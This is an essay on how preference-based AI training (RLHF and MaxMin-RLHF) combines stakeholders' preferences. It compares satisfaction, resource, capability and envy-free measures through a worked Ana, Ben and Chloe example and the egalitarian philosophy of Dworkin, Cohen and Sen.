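# Resources, capabilities or envy-freeness instead of satisfaction when aggregating stakeholders' preferences in AI training

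## How aggregating satisfaction rewards people who are hard to please

Preference-based training is the standard method for making an AI system behave the way people want. Developers collect people's judgements, either comparisons of two outputs or ratings of single ones, and fit a model that predicts them. They then adjust the system until its outputs score well on that model. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use on the language models behind chatbots. When a system has many users, its stakeholders (the people or groups whose preferences should shape it) disagree with each other, so somebody has to choose a rule for combining what they want.

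Most such rules use satisfaction, a number the training process assigns to measure how well an outcome meets a stakeholder's preferences. Several give extra weight to stakeholders with low satisfaction, with good reason, since they are often a minority whose preferences the majority has overridden. But these rules also give extra weight to people whose satisfaction is low because they are hard to please or pretend to be.

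### From comparisons to a reward model

RLHF has three steps, which Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, set out in their usual form. A developer first fine-tunes a language model on good examples of the task. The developer then has the model produce two responses to the same prompt, asks people which one they prefer, and fits a reward model, which gives every response a score $r$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which only the gap between two scores matters:

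$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, the person is equally likely to pick either. If the scores differ by 1, the person picks the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a difference of 4 raises this to 98%. In the last step, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

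Fitting a single reward model to everyone's answers settles their disagreements in a way nobody chose. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. Half of a population values options A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. Every option wins half of the pooled comparisons, so the reward model cannot identify B as the compromise and may favor A or C by chance. Training a separate reward model for each half preserves the information about what each half values, but a plain average still ties all three options at ½. Only a rule that depends specifically on the lower of the two scores selects B.

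The problem is worse when groups differ in size. Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, on simulated feedback in which 80% of users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Trained with a single reward model, GPT-2 wrote positive text that was longer than the minority wanted. In a larger experiment with two groups of equal size, a single reward model predicted about 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, it predicted 72% of the first group's choices and 42% of the second's, which is worse than guessing.

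### Averages, power means and maximin

Suppose that each of $n$ stakeholders has a separate reward model, and write $V_i$ for the satisfaction of stakeholder $i$ under some outcome. The simplest rule picks the outcome with the highest average, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i V_i$. The power mean generalises it for positive values:

$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V_i^{\alpha}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

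At $\alpha = 1$ this is the plain average. As $\alpha$ falls, low values count for more. At $\alpha = 0$ the formula becomes the geometric mean, which economists call Nash welfare, and as $\alpha$ goes to minus infinity it becomes $\min_i V_i$, the satisfaction of the worst-off stakeholder. The maximin rule makes this minimum as large as possible. Outside AI, *Optimal Voting* (2026) uses the same family of formulas to judge the results of elections.

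MaxMin-RLHF brought the extreme member of the family into language-model training. Its objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r_u(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the language model in training, $r_u$ is the reward model of group $u$, and the last term is the drift penalty. Developers often do not know who belongs to which group. The method therefore alternates between assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts their answers and refitting each reward model on the people assigned to it. Training then proceeds in rounds. Each round finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the language model to raise that group's reward. A group that stays lowest receives every update, whatever the reason for its low score.

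The rule does fix the problem that motivated it. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators, trained a 7-billion-parameter model, and measured how often each group preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. For one pair of groups, the rates were 57.5% and 60.0% with MaxMin-RLHF, compared with 55.1% and 45.1% with a single reward model trained on a ten-to-one mix of the same groups. The test used only 50 prompts, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the minority also gained in the other pairs of groups.

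Later work has mostly kept the objective and tried to fix its weaknesses. *Projection Optimization* (2025) proves that MaxMin-RLHF corresponds to an exponent of minus infinity in a wider family of rules, and *MPO* (2025) argues that training several reward models against competing objectives takes a lot of compute and is unstable. The most relevant follow-up here, *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025), reran the film-review experiment with smaller and smaller minorities. It found that under MaxMin-RLHF a minority must make up roughly 20% of the population before it does about as well as the majority. The error in a group's reward model shrinks only as that group supplies more data, so the estimates maximin uses are least reliable for the small groups it is meant to protect. *SharedRep-RLHF* instead learns features common to all groups from everyone's answers and fits only a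 short list of weights for each group, which raised win rates by up to 20%.

In these methods "effort" means update steps on one model. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study a case where the thing to divide is an explicit budget. A developer can afford human labels for only some comparisons, and an AI model guesses the rest. Each person $i$ has a figure $U_i$ for how accurately the labels represent their preferences, and a power-type objective combines these figures. The priority of one more human label for person $i$ is then approximately

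$$(\text{expected improvement}) \times w_i \times (U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho-1}$$

where $w_i$ is a fixed weight, $\varepsilon$ a small constant and $\rho$ the exponent. At one of the settings they tested, $\rho=-5$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, a person at 0.6 gets about 4.2 times the priority of a person at 0.9 for the same expected improvement. With human labels on a fifth of the comparisons, this kind of allocation recovered 75–86% of the gap between training on AI guesses alone and training on the true labels. The figure here is label accuracy and not satisfaction, and the method computes it from model predictions before anyone answers. Nobody can lower their own figure by answering differently. Satisfaction offers no such protection.

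### Ana, Ben and Chloe

In a small example, Ana, Ben and Chloe each get a personalised version of an assistant, and they share 100 units of personalisation effort, such as hours of tuning or human labels. Each person's satisfaction starts at 0 and rises with every unit used on their version, by 1 for Ana and Ben and by 0.25 for Chloe.

Maximin equalises satisfaction here, because whenever one person is less satisfied than the others, moving effort to that person raises the minimum. Chloe needs four units of effort for every one that Ana or Ben gets, so Ana and Ben get 16.7 units each, Chloe gets 66.7, and everyone ends at a satisfaction of 16.7. An equal split would give each person 33.3 units, with Ana and Ben at a satisfaction of 33.3 and Chloe at 8.3. Compared with the equal split, maximin doubles Chloe's satisfaction, halves Ana's and Ben's, and lowers the total from 75 to 50.

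For any exponent $\alpha$ below 1, each person's share is proportional to the satisfaction they get per unit, raised to the power $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$.

| Exponent | Units for Ana, Ben, Chloe | Satisfaction of Ana, Ben, Chloe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 50, 50, 0 | 50, 50, 0 |
| 0.5 | 44.4, 44.4, 11.1 | 44.4, 44.4, 2.8 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 33.3, 33.3, 8.3 |
| −1 | 25, 25, 50 | 25, 25, 12.5 |
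| −5 | 19.3, 19.3, 61.4 | 19.3, 19.3, 15.3 |
| −∞ (maximin) | 16.7, 16.7, 66.7 | 16.7, 16.7, 16.7 |

Being hard to please therefore gets Chloe a larger share than Ana or Ben only when the exponent is below zero. At exactly zero, her 0.25 drops out of the calculation. Above zero she gets a smaller share. Under the plain average she gets nothing, and any division between Ana and Ben does equally well, because a unit spent on her produces a quarter of the satisfaction it would produce for either of them. That harsh treatment of people like Chloe is a large part of why people choose maximin.

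### What a report can carry

All of this takes the satisfaction figures as given, but comparisons do not supply them. Adding 10 to every score in Chloe's reward model leaves the gaps between scores unchanged, so the model predicts the same choices. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that when scores can be fitted to comparisons at all, they are unique only up to such a constant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a reward model's raw score should not be read as an absolute level of utility. In a toy example about keeping or replacing an engine, from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) recovered rewards that were 0.76 too low at low mileage and 0.10 too high at high mileage, yet every predicted preference was still correct.

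Under maximin, the result depends on the missing constant. Suppose the developer's scale puts Chloe 25 points higher, so that her satisfaction is 25 points plus 0.25 per unit. Her choices between versions stay the same, but she no longer has a claim to extra effort. Maximin now gives all three people 33.3 units, since Chloe reaches 33.3 points with that amount. Zhong and colleagues add such a constant to keep all values positive, and note that different constants may lead to different best policies.

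The average does not have this problem, because adding a constant to one person's satisfaction changes the average by the same amount under every outcome. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) classifies the average as needing only comparable units across people, and maximin as needing comparable levels. Levels are hard to infer from comparisons. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that scores for poems can't be compared with scores for code if nobody ever compared a poem with a piece of code. The same is true by default of different people's scores, since Ana's comparisons don't link her scores to Chloe's.

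Levels have to come from somewhere else, such as ratings (Chloe gives her assistant 3 out of 10) or a convention about the zero point. The egalitarian bargaining rule in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) subtracts from each party's value what that party would get if bargaining failed, then compares what remains. The example of Ana, Ben and Chloe similarly sets everyone's satisfaction with an unpersonalised assistant to 0. This convention is reasonable, but it is a moral choice rather than a measurement. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that any comparison of satisfaction between people needs a justification that utility theory alone cannot provide.

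Once the zero is set, comparisons can supply the rest of Chloe's figure. If each person chooses between their current version and one with four more units of effort, then under the Bradley–Terry formula Ana picks the better version 98% of the time and Chloe 73%. Chloe's low gain in satisfaction per unit of effort appears in the data as indecision.

### Why Chloe's figure might be low

Chloe may want every answer in elegant prose with hand-checked references and get little satisfaction from ordinary improvements. Philosophers call this an expensive taste, a preference that takes more resources than other people's to satisfy to the same degree.

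Chloe may instead want what Ana wants, but in a language with little training data. The same hour of tuning then yields a smaller improvement for her. Mukherjee and colleagues found that scarce data produce unreliable reward estimates, which suggests that the developer also has a less accurate estimate of what she wants.

Alternatively, Chloe's true figure could be 1, like everyone else's, and she could be lying. This would be strategic understatement, which means reporting less satisfaction than one has in order to get more. It takes little skill here, since she can give low ratings or answer some comparisons at random.

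The ratings and choice frequencies can be the same in all three cases. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, calls the general difficulty the inversion problem, where the cause of behaviour can't be inferred from the behaviour alone because habit, fatigue, context and strategy all shape it. More data of the same kind will not help, because a larger sample only estimates the 0.25 more precisely.

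Yet most people would want to treat the three Chloes differently. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued against equalising satisfaction by contrasting the first two. As *Dworkin's Paradox* (2012) summarises the contrast, extra help seems right for a person with a handicap and much less so for a person with expensive tastes. Few would defend any extra help for the liar, but she does best of all. Had she reported honestly, she, Ana and Ben would all have had a rate of 1, and maximin would have given each of them 33.3 units and a satisfaction of 33.3. Her false report brings her 66.7 units, which she enjoys at the full rate, so her true satisfaction doubles to 66.7 while Ana's and Ben's halve to 16.7. The developer's figures still show all three people equally satisfied, at 16.7 each. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025)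 proves that people can also gain by misreporting their preferences under MaxMin-RLHF.

### Changing the measure and keeping the rule

Maximin is a rule for combining numbers, and choosing which numbers to combine is a separate decision. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) explains that a principle such as equality needs an account of what counts as a good outcome, which could be preference satisfaction, income and assets, or the ability to do certain things. A developer can therefore keep maximin and change what the system measures, instead of looking for a milder exponent. For example, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) applies an inequality-averse formula, of the kind that welfare economists apply to well-being, to how much power each person has to reach their goals.

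Under a resource measure, how well a stakeholder is treated depends on what they receive, regardless of how much it satisfies them. Maximin over units of effort gives Ana, Ben and Chloe 33.3 units each, and Chloe's figure of 0.25 doesn't affect the result, whether or not it is true.

A capability measure covers what a person is able to do or be, whether or not they choose it. For an assistant, it might measure whether Chloe can get a correct letter to her landlord in her own language. This allows for differences in conversion, meaning that some people can do less with the same resources through no choice of their own. The Chloe whose language is neglected has a claim under this measure, but the Chloe who likes polish probably doesn't. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops a related idea formally, with an axiomatic rule for combining measures of individual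 power across a population.

Envy-freeness doesn't require a common scale. A division is envy-free if nobody, judging by their own preferences, prefers another person's share to their own. The maximin division isn't envy-free, because Ana has 16.7 units and would rather have Chloe's 66.7 to spend on her own version. The equal split is envy-free because everyone's share is the same.

Shares of this kind exist only if there are personalised versions of the system. MaxMin-RLHF and the method of Zhong and colleagues both produce one shared model that behaves the same way for all stakeholders. Developers do not always have to build a shared model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that parties who disagree can each run their own system where it imposes little on outsiders. With a shared model, though, Ana and Chloe receive the same system and have nothing to swap, and an hour spent on Chloe's language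 may change the answers Ana gets.

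## Giving each stakeholder an equal budget

A developer who compares people by their resources has to decide what counts as a resource. In a real training run, the 100 units of personalisation effort that Ana, Ben and Chloe shared could stand for any of several things.

| Resource | What a stakeholder receives | Effect on other people |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling quota | A number of human comparisons or ratings that show the system what this person wants | They get fewer labels, though labels for one person can also help similar people |
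| Weight in the loss | A multiplier on this person's examples in the error that training reduces | Only relative weights matter, so they lose influence |
| Adapter capacity | Extra parameters that serve this person alone, on top of a common base model | They have less memory and training time |
| Inference compute | More computation per answer, for longer reasoning or several drafts | They have less hardware at busy times |
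| Priority slots | An earlier place in the queue | They wait longer |

People can have equal amounts of one resource and very unequal amounts of another. Suppose Ana has supplied 900 comparisons and Chloe 100. If every comparison has the same weight in the loss, Ana's preferences have nine times the total weight of Chloe's. The developer can equalise the totals by counting each of Chloe's comparisons nine times, but Chloe has still supplied only a ninth as many comparisons as Ana, so her reward model will probably be less accurate.

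Reward is not in the table, although Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, treat it as the thing to divide. Their starting point is that a reward model can rank the two responses in every pair correctly and still score one kind of data much higher than another, for example long answers. They define each share as a margin $a_i$, the gap between the scores of the preferred and the rejected response, and train the reward model to keep the margins even as well as to predict choices. One of their measures of evenness is Jain's index, which equals 1 when all $n$ margins are the same:

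$$J = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i a_i^2}$$

This brought the rewards for helpful and harmless data closer together, as intended. The shares belong to kinds of data, but a developer could apply the same index to people. Four more units of effort raise Ana's and Ben's rewards by 4 and Chloe's by 1, so the index is 0.82. If the developer multiplies all of Chloe's rewards by four, the index rises to 1 because the number representing her satisfaction has changed, although she has received no extra labels or compute. Ouyang and colleagues also call reward an "infinite resource" and drop the limit on the total. Without a limit, a larger share for one person doesn't leave less for the others, and a resource measure is supposed to track that tradeoff.

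### Dworkin's case against equal welfare

The philosophical argument for measuring resources comes from Dworkin's *What Is Equality?* (1981). Under equality of welfare, a community transfers resources between people until no further transfer would make their welfare more equal. Equality of resources applies the same test to people's shares of the resources instead. Welfare can mean enjoyment or having one's preferences fulfilled, and the satisfaction scores in AI training are closest to the second meaning.

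Dworkin grants that equal welfare has an immediate appeal, because resources are only means, and equalising bank balances without caring what the money does for people looks like a kind of fetishism. Equal welfare also explains why a parent writing a will might leave extra money to a blind child. But it would also give extra to a child with a taste for champagne, which counts against it because an expensive taste, unlike a handicap, does not seem to justify extra money.

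A second example is closer to the problem of ratings. Jack and Jill have the same resources, health, success at work and day-to-day enjoyment. Jack thinks any busy, engaged life is valuable, while Jill has much higher standards and so rates her life low. Dworkin sees no reason to transfer anything from Jack to Jill, because they differ only in their beliefs about what makes a life good. A user who gives an assistant 4 out of 10 because she compares it with a perfect one is in Jill's position.

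Who counts as worse off can depend on the baseline, even if we try to correct for Jill's standards by asking her and Jack to compare their lives with the best or the worst life they can imagine. Jack may think his life is far better than the worst and far worse than the best, while Jill thinks hers is close to both. Jill is then worse off if we measure from the worst life, but Jack is worse off if we measure from the best. This is the same difficulty as the missing zero point in a reward model, and Dworkin doubts that any choice of baseline would solve it.

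The relevant test for Dworkin seems to be how much a person can *reasonably* regret not having. Nobody can reasonably regret lacking an unfairly large share, so this test already requires an account of fair shares, and Dworkin concludes that equal welfare can't supply one without contradicting itself. The philosopher G. A. Cohen replies in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989) that fair shares might simply be those that give people equal opportunity for welfare. That seems right, so the case against equal welfare rests mostly on the examples of Jill and the champagne drinker.

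### An auction with equal purchasing power

In the second part of the essay, Dworkin imagines shipwreck survivors on a desert island who each get the same number of clamshells to bid for the island's resources. The result must be envy-free, meaning that no survivor prefers another's bundle of resources to their own. Dworkin calls this the envy test. An equal-budget market passes it because anyone who preferred another survivor's bundle could have bought that one instead.

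The same procedure works for training resources. Suppose a developer has one unit of expert labels and one unit of inference compute, both of which can be split. Ana's satisfaction rises by 0.75 per unit of labels and 0.25 per unit of compute, while Ben's rises by 0.25 per unit of labels and 0.75 per unit of compute. Each gets one credit, which is worthless outside the auction.

At a price of one credit per unit for both goods, Ana gets 0.75 from a credit spent on labels and 0.25 from a credit spent on compute, so she buys the labels. Ben's values are the reverse, so he buys the compute. Both goods sell out and both people spend their whole budgets, so these prices clear the market. Ana and Ben each get 0.75, whereas each would have got $0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.5$ if the developer had given them half of each good.

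The half-and-half division also passes the envy test, since the two bundles are identical. Clayton (2000), in *The Resources of Liberal Equality*, notes that Dworkin treats the test as necessary but not sufficient, because a division can pass it and still be arbitrary. For example, a developer could spend the whole budget on English-speaking annotators before the auction opens. A stakeholder who needs another language would have nothing useful to bid for, but the division would still pass the test because she wouldn't envy anyone else's bundle.

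The market gives the developer an exchange rate between unlike goods. If one person has 500 labels and another has 200 labels and a faster queue, nobody can tell whether their shares are equal without knowing how many labels the faster queue is worth. The lecture notes *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2019) point out that if Dworkin is right, the idea of an equal share has no definite content apart from market exchange, which is an unusual position because people normally blame markets for inequality.

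Chloe, who has expensive tastes, now joins the auction with a credit of her own. She has the same priorities as Ana but gets a quarter as much from each good, 0.1875 per unit of labels and 0.0625 per unit of compute. The market clears when labels cost 2 credits and compute costs 1. Ana and Chloe buy half the labels each and Ben again buys all the compute, so Ana ends up at 0.375, Ben at 0.75 and Chloe at 0.09. Maximin would give Chloe three quarters of each good and leave everyone at 0.19.

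Chloe's low return doesn't affect the prices. She decides what to buy by comparing labels with compute, and labels are worth three times as much to her as compute whether her figures are 0.75 and 0.25 or a quarter of those. Her bids don't reflect how satisfied she will be, so the other two don't have to make up for her low return.

Chloe is worse off because she wants something that other people also want, and so is Ana. Ana had all the labels before Chloe arrived and now has half, because any label one of them buys is unavailable to the other. Ben is better off than both of them only because nobody else wants much compute. It is harder to say whether that is fair than whether Chloe should get extra for being hard to please, and Cohen's objections depend on the answer.

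### Insurance for people with bad luck

Equal money does not compensate for differences in ability. Even if a blind survivor and a sighted one left the auction with identical bundles, the sighted one could do far more with hers. Clayton explains that Dworkin does not apply the envy test to physical and mental abilities, since people can't transfer them, and uses a hypothetical insurance market instead.

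The scheme depends on a distinction between option luck and brute luck. Option luck is the result of a gamble that a person could have declined, such as buying a lottery ticket. Brute luck is luck that a person could not avoid, such as a condition present from birth. *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2017), an earlier edition of the lecture notes, presents Dworkin's point that insurance turns brute luck into option luck, because someone who could have bought cover and didn't has taken a gamble. But nobody can buy cover against a disability they already have. The scheme therefore gives disabled people the cover that well-informed people with equal resources would buy, on average, if they didn't know their own chances of having the disability.

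If Chloe's language has little training data, she is the obvious candidate for an insurance payout. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each hold 33.3 units of effort, and each thinks there is a one-in-three chance of being the person who gets only 0.25 per unit. Each then contributes a premium of 8.3 units to a policy that gives that person 25 units. After the payout, Chloe has 50 units and Ana and Ben have 25 each.

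How much cover people would want depends on their attitude to risk. The figure of 25 is right for people who weigh good and bad outcomes as the power mean with exponent −1 does. The resulting division is the same one this exponent gave earlier, because someone with an equal chance of being any of the three people maximises the same formula as a developer who cares about all three. With an exponent of zero or above, the buyers would want no cover, because a unit of effort does so little for the person with bad luck that they would rather have it if they had good luck. Chloe would then get only her 33.3 units.

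The insurance scheme brings satisfaction back into the calculation, but Chloe can't raise her payout by giving low ratings. The payout depends on what an average buyer would want and on how much data exists in Chloe's language, which the developer can check. However, somebody has to estimate how much risk these imaginary buyers would accept, and people with serious disadvantages could gain or lose a great deal depending on that estimate.

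### Auctions among AI agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper largely from Google DeepMind, proposes auctions of this kind for AI agents that act for their users. Every user would receive the same initial amount of a virtual currency, which their agents would use to bid for computational power, access to proprietary datasets, high-priority slots for running tasks, and specialised tools and model components. An agent's bid should reflect how strongly its user wants the item, and large bids might need the user's approval. Users could also receive new credits from time to time, so that the allocation keeps up with changes in what they want.

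The agents are the bidders, not goods for sale, and some users will have more capable agents than others. The equal currency is meant to offset that advantage by giving users with weak agents the same purchasing power as everyone else. Dworkin likewise keeps people's talents out of the island auction. According to Cohen, this is because talented people would otherwise envy less talented people's combination of work and income.

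Tomašev and colleagues doubt that equal currency would be enough. A more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more out of the resources it wins, and they cite early studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. They also worry about people who have no agent or don't want one to bid for them, since the auction takes no account of people who don't take part. They say these people would need additional mechanisms, but they don't specify any.

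Bidding skill would be at least as serious a problem in training. Few people know what a larger adapter would do for them, so a program would probably have to bid on their behalf, using a model of their preferences. Mukherjee and colleagues found that such models are least reliable for small groups. An equal budget protects a minority from being outspent, but its bidding program may still spend the budget on things the minority doesn't value.

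Tomašev and colleagues also mention the "price of fairness", the total welfare lost when a division has to be fair. In the auction with Chloe, the highest possible total is 1.5, which requires giving Ana all the labels and Ben all the compute. The equal-budget market reaches 1.22 and maximin 0.56. A developer has to compare satisfaction between people to calculate these totals, but not to run the auction.

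This proposal is for agents that people already use. Among training methods, MaxMin-RLHF and those of Ding and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues do not give each stakeholder an equal budget.

### Tastes that nobody chose

Cohen agrees with Dworkin that people who cultivate expensive tastes should not get extra money to satisfy them. Dworkin's example is Louis, who has taught himself to need vintage claret and plovers' eggs. Dworkin would refuse him because he already has a fair share of resources, whereas Cohen would refuse him because he chose his taste. This difference matters for people who did not choose their expensive tastes.

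Paul loves photography, which is expensive, and Fred loves fishing, which is cheap, so Fred can afford his hobby and Paul can't. This arrangement passes the envy test, because Paul could afford to fish as easily as Fred does. But Paul hates fishing and can't help it. Cohen would subsidise Paul's photography. He argues more generally that egalitarians should compensate people for any disadvantage that doesn't reflect their own choices, whether it is a lack of resources or of welfare.

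In another of Cohen's cases, a man can move his arms better than most people but suffers severe pain afterwards. Most people would want him to have an expensive medicine that prevents the pain. He doesn't lack any ability, so the reason must be the pain itself. Similarly, a user who gets migraines from dense text may be able to read and use every answer from an assistant as well as Ana can, and still have a good claim to a version that doesn't cause them.

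Dworkin answers that people identify with their tastes. A taste is part of a person's view of what is worth having, and it would be strange for someone to call that view a misfortune and ask others to compensate them for it. Cravings are an exception, because Dworkin is willing to treat a taste as a handicap if the person wishes she did not have it. T. M. Scanlon's example of religion in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare* (1986) supports this answer. Some believers have a religion that makes heavy demands or causes them a lot of guilt. Equal welfare would entitle them to compensation, but they hold their beliefs because they think them true, and few would describe their faith as bad luck.

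Cohen replies that a person can be glad to have a taste and still regret that it is expensive to satisfy. Someone who loves rarely performed music doesn't want to stop loving it, but would like the recordings to be cheaper. Allowing people to insure also changes where the line between tastes and handicaps falls. When Cohen asked about people who are gloomy by nature, Dworkin suggested finding out whether they would have insured against gloominess. If people could have insured against gloominess, it is hard to see why they could not also have insured against tastes that turn out to be expensive.

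Cohen later went further and treated identification with a taste as a reason *for* compensation. As Knight (2009) describes the revised position in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*, some tastes rest on a judgement that the thing is valuable, and we can't reasonably expect people to give these up, even if they chose to develop them. Other tastes, such as Cohen's own liking for Diet Coke, involve no such judgement, and people who choose to develop them should not be compensated for them. Knight argues that this distinction fails because almost any chosen taste can be traced to some judgement of value, if only that it is good to try new things. Cohen would therefore have to compensate nearly everyone, including the champagne drinker, which brings back equal welfare.

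The examples of Paul and the man with painful arms still seem convincing, and a resource measure handles both badly. But to follow Cohen, a developer would have to know how satisfied each person is and how they came to have their tastes. Preference comparisons don't reliably reveal either, and people who stand to gain would have an incentive to say that they can't help what they want. Cohen acknowledges such practical problems, but thinks they only limit how far we should pursue equal welfare and don't show that it is the wrong ideal. For someone designing a training procedure, they may still be reason enough not to follow him.

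### Whether equal resources turn into equal welfare

*Equality of Resources Implies Equality of Welfare* (Roemer, 1986) raises a more radical objection. It lists conditions that any method of equalising resources should meet, and proves that the only method satisfying them across a wide range of economies is one that gives everyone equal utility, the economist's term for welfare. If the conditions are acceptable, equality of resources is not a separate position from equality of welfare.

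The proof depends on a broad notion of what a resource is. Scanlon, responding to a companion paper in which Roemer states the theorem, discusses the story that motivates the theorem. Andrea and Bob both consume corn, but Bob gets less satisfaction from it because of his level of endorphins, chemicals in the body that affect how good people feel. If endorphins are a resource, then Bob has fewer resources than Andrea when they have the same amount of corn, and someone who believes in equal resources should give him more corn.

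Applying this reasoning to Chloe leads back to maximin. Her 0.25 must have some cause, perhaps in her brain or her upbringing. If the developer counts that cause as a lack of resources, her bundle is smaller than Ana's until extra effort makes up for it.

Scanlon argues that the theorem assumes its conclusion. One of Roemer's conditions requires the method to choose the same division of goods in two situations whenever the possible divisions have the same consequences for utility, even if the goods are completely different. Food and violin lessons, for example, must be shared out in the same way if the utility figures match. This makes sense to someone who already thinks that only utility counts, but someone who cares about resources will want to know which goods are being divided, and Roemer's framework leaves out that information.

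This reply requires the developer to list the resources that count and justify the list. Scanlon suggests looking for interests that people share despite their different preferences, such as food, shelter and education, and counting the things that serve them. Labels, compute and adapter capacity would be fairly easy to defend in this way, since almost anyone can use them to get a better assistant. Endorphins and a cheerful temperament affect how much people enjoy the result, but developers can't distribute them. Roemer's theorem is still a reason for caution about extending the list, because each time a developer adds another cause of low satisfaction, the resource measure becomes more like the satisfaction measure it was supposed to replace.

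### Three Chloes with the same budget

Each cell in the table below shows how many of the 100 units of effort that version of Chloe would receive, followed by her true satisfaction. The last column assumes that the insurance scheme covers only scarce language data and that its imaginary buyers have the attitude to risk described above.

| Why Chloe's figure is low | Maximin | Equal budgets | Equal budgets with insurance |
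|---|---|---|---|
| She likes polished prose | 66.7 → 16.7 | 33.3 → 8.3 | 33.3 → 8.3 |
| Her language has little data | 66.7 → 16.7 | 33.3 → 8.3 | 50 → 12.5 |
| She is lying | 66.7 → 66.7 | 33.3 → 33.3 | 33.3 → 33.3 |

The Chloe who likes polish can spend her whole budget on expert editors, but she will get fewer improvements than Ana gets from ordinary annotators. Dworkin would not compensate her for the difference. Cohen would ask whether she could have avoided wanting polished prose and, in his later work, also whether she believes that good prose matters, in which case he would probably give her more.

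Equal budgets alone give nothing extra to the Chloe whose language has little data, which is Amartya Sen's objection about conversion. Chloe may be even worse off if the work on her language has a large fixed cost. Cohen supposes that fishing is cheap in his example because many people fish, so manufacturers can produce the equipment on a large scale. The cost per person also depends on the number of users for a good collection of texts in a language, because the collection costs about the same whether ten people or ten thousand will use it. Speakers of a widely spoken language can share that cost, but Chloe would have to pay most of it from her own budget, and she didn't choose how many people speak her language. The insurance scheme can correct for this if the developer takes the fixed cost into account when setting the payout.

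If Chloe gives falsely low ratings, she gets what she would have got by telling the truth, because low ratings don't earn her credits and she can't claim the insurance payout unless she speaks a language that the developer can verify is short of data. She may still gain by misstating how much she wants labels compared with compute, because that affects the auction prices.

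## Measuring what each stakeholder is able to do

The economist Amartya Sen is known for objecting that equal resources do less for some people than for others, as they do for the Chloe whose language has little training data. His *Equality of What?* (1979) argues against several accounts of equality, including that of the philosopher John Rawls, who compares people by their "primary goods", meaning resources in a broad sense that includes rights, liberties and opportunities as well as income. But people's needs vary with health, climate, working conditions and even body size, so two people with the same primary goods may be able to do very different things. *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (2003), by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, retells Sen's best-known example, in which a wheelchair user needs more resources than other people to get around equally well.

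Sen also opposed measuring satisfaction. Suppose a disabled person gets half as much utility from any given income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. Maximising total utility gives the pleasure-wizard more money, so the disabled person has a lower income and also gets less utility from it. The plain average treated Chloe similarly. Maximin avoids this, but it helps anyone who is hard to please, disabled or not.

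People can also be too easy to please, which is the reverse of the problem with expensive tastes. Nussbaum describes adaptive preferences, which people have adjusted to a bad situation. Sen found them among women who had got used to second-class status. Someone who has never had a usable assistant in her own language may give a poor one 8 out of 10. If Ana rates her own assistant 6, maximin moves effort from this person to Ana.

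### Functionings, capabilities and conversion

Sen's alternative is to compare people by what they can do and be. In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) explain that a functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as taking part in a strike or being well nourished, and a capability is a functioning that a person could really achieve if they chose to. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving both go without food, but only the one who is fasting has the capability to be well nourished.

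How well someone converts resources into capabilities depends on personal factors such as metabolism and reading skills, social factors such as norms about who should go to school, and environmental factors such as climate. A bicycle greatly extends what people can do in the Netherlands, which has good cycle paths, but adds much less in a desert.

Suppose Ana and Chloe each want to get their landlord to repair the heating. How much an assistant helps each of them depends on how well she can read the letter it drafts, how much training text exists in her language, and whether the landlord will accept a letter in that language. A developer can partly make up for scarce text by spending more effort on Chloe's version, but tuning won't change which languages the landlord accepts. A capability measure counts both obstacles, so it can show that Chloe is badly off even when more training effort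 wouldn't help her.

### Who decides which capabilities count

Everyone has countless capabilities, and most of them don't matter much, so Nussbaum names ten central ones: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation with other people; relations with other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. She starts from the idea of a life worthy of human dignity, and holds that a society is fully just only if it guarantees everyone some threshold level of all ten. Ratti and Graves note that it isn't clear where the threshold lies.

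Sen declines to give such a list, and Nussbaum thinks this leaves the approach too vague to guide anyone. Some freedoms are trivial, some limit other freedoms, and some are bad, such as the capability to become a hitman, which Ratti and Graves mention. In *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, Jansson (2016) takes Sen's view to be that people should deliberate about which capabilities they have reason to value, and that theorists should not settle this in advance. Jansson objects that this assumes deliberation is valuable before any deliberation has established that it is. The objection seems right but not very damaging, since any procedure for choosing a list has to start from some assumption.

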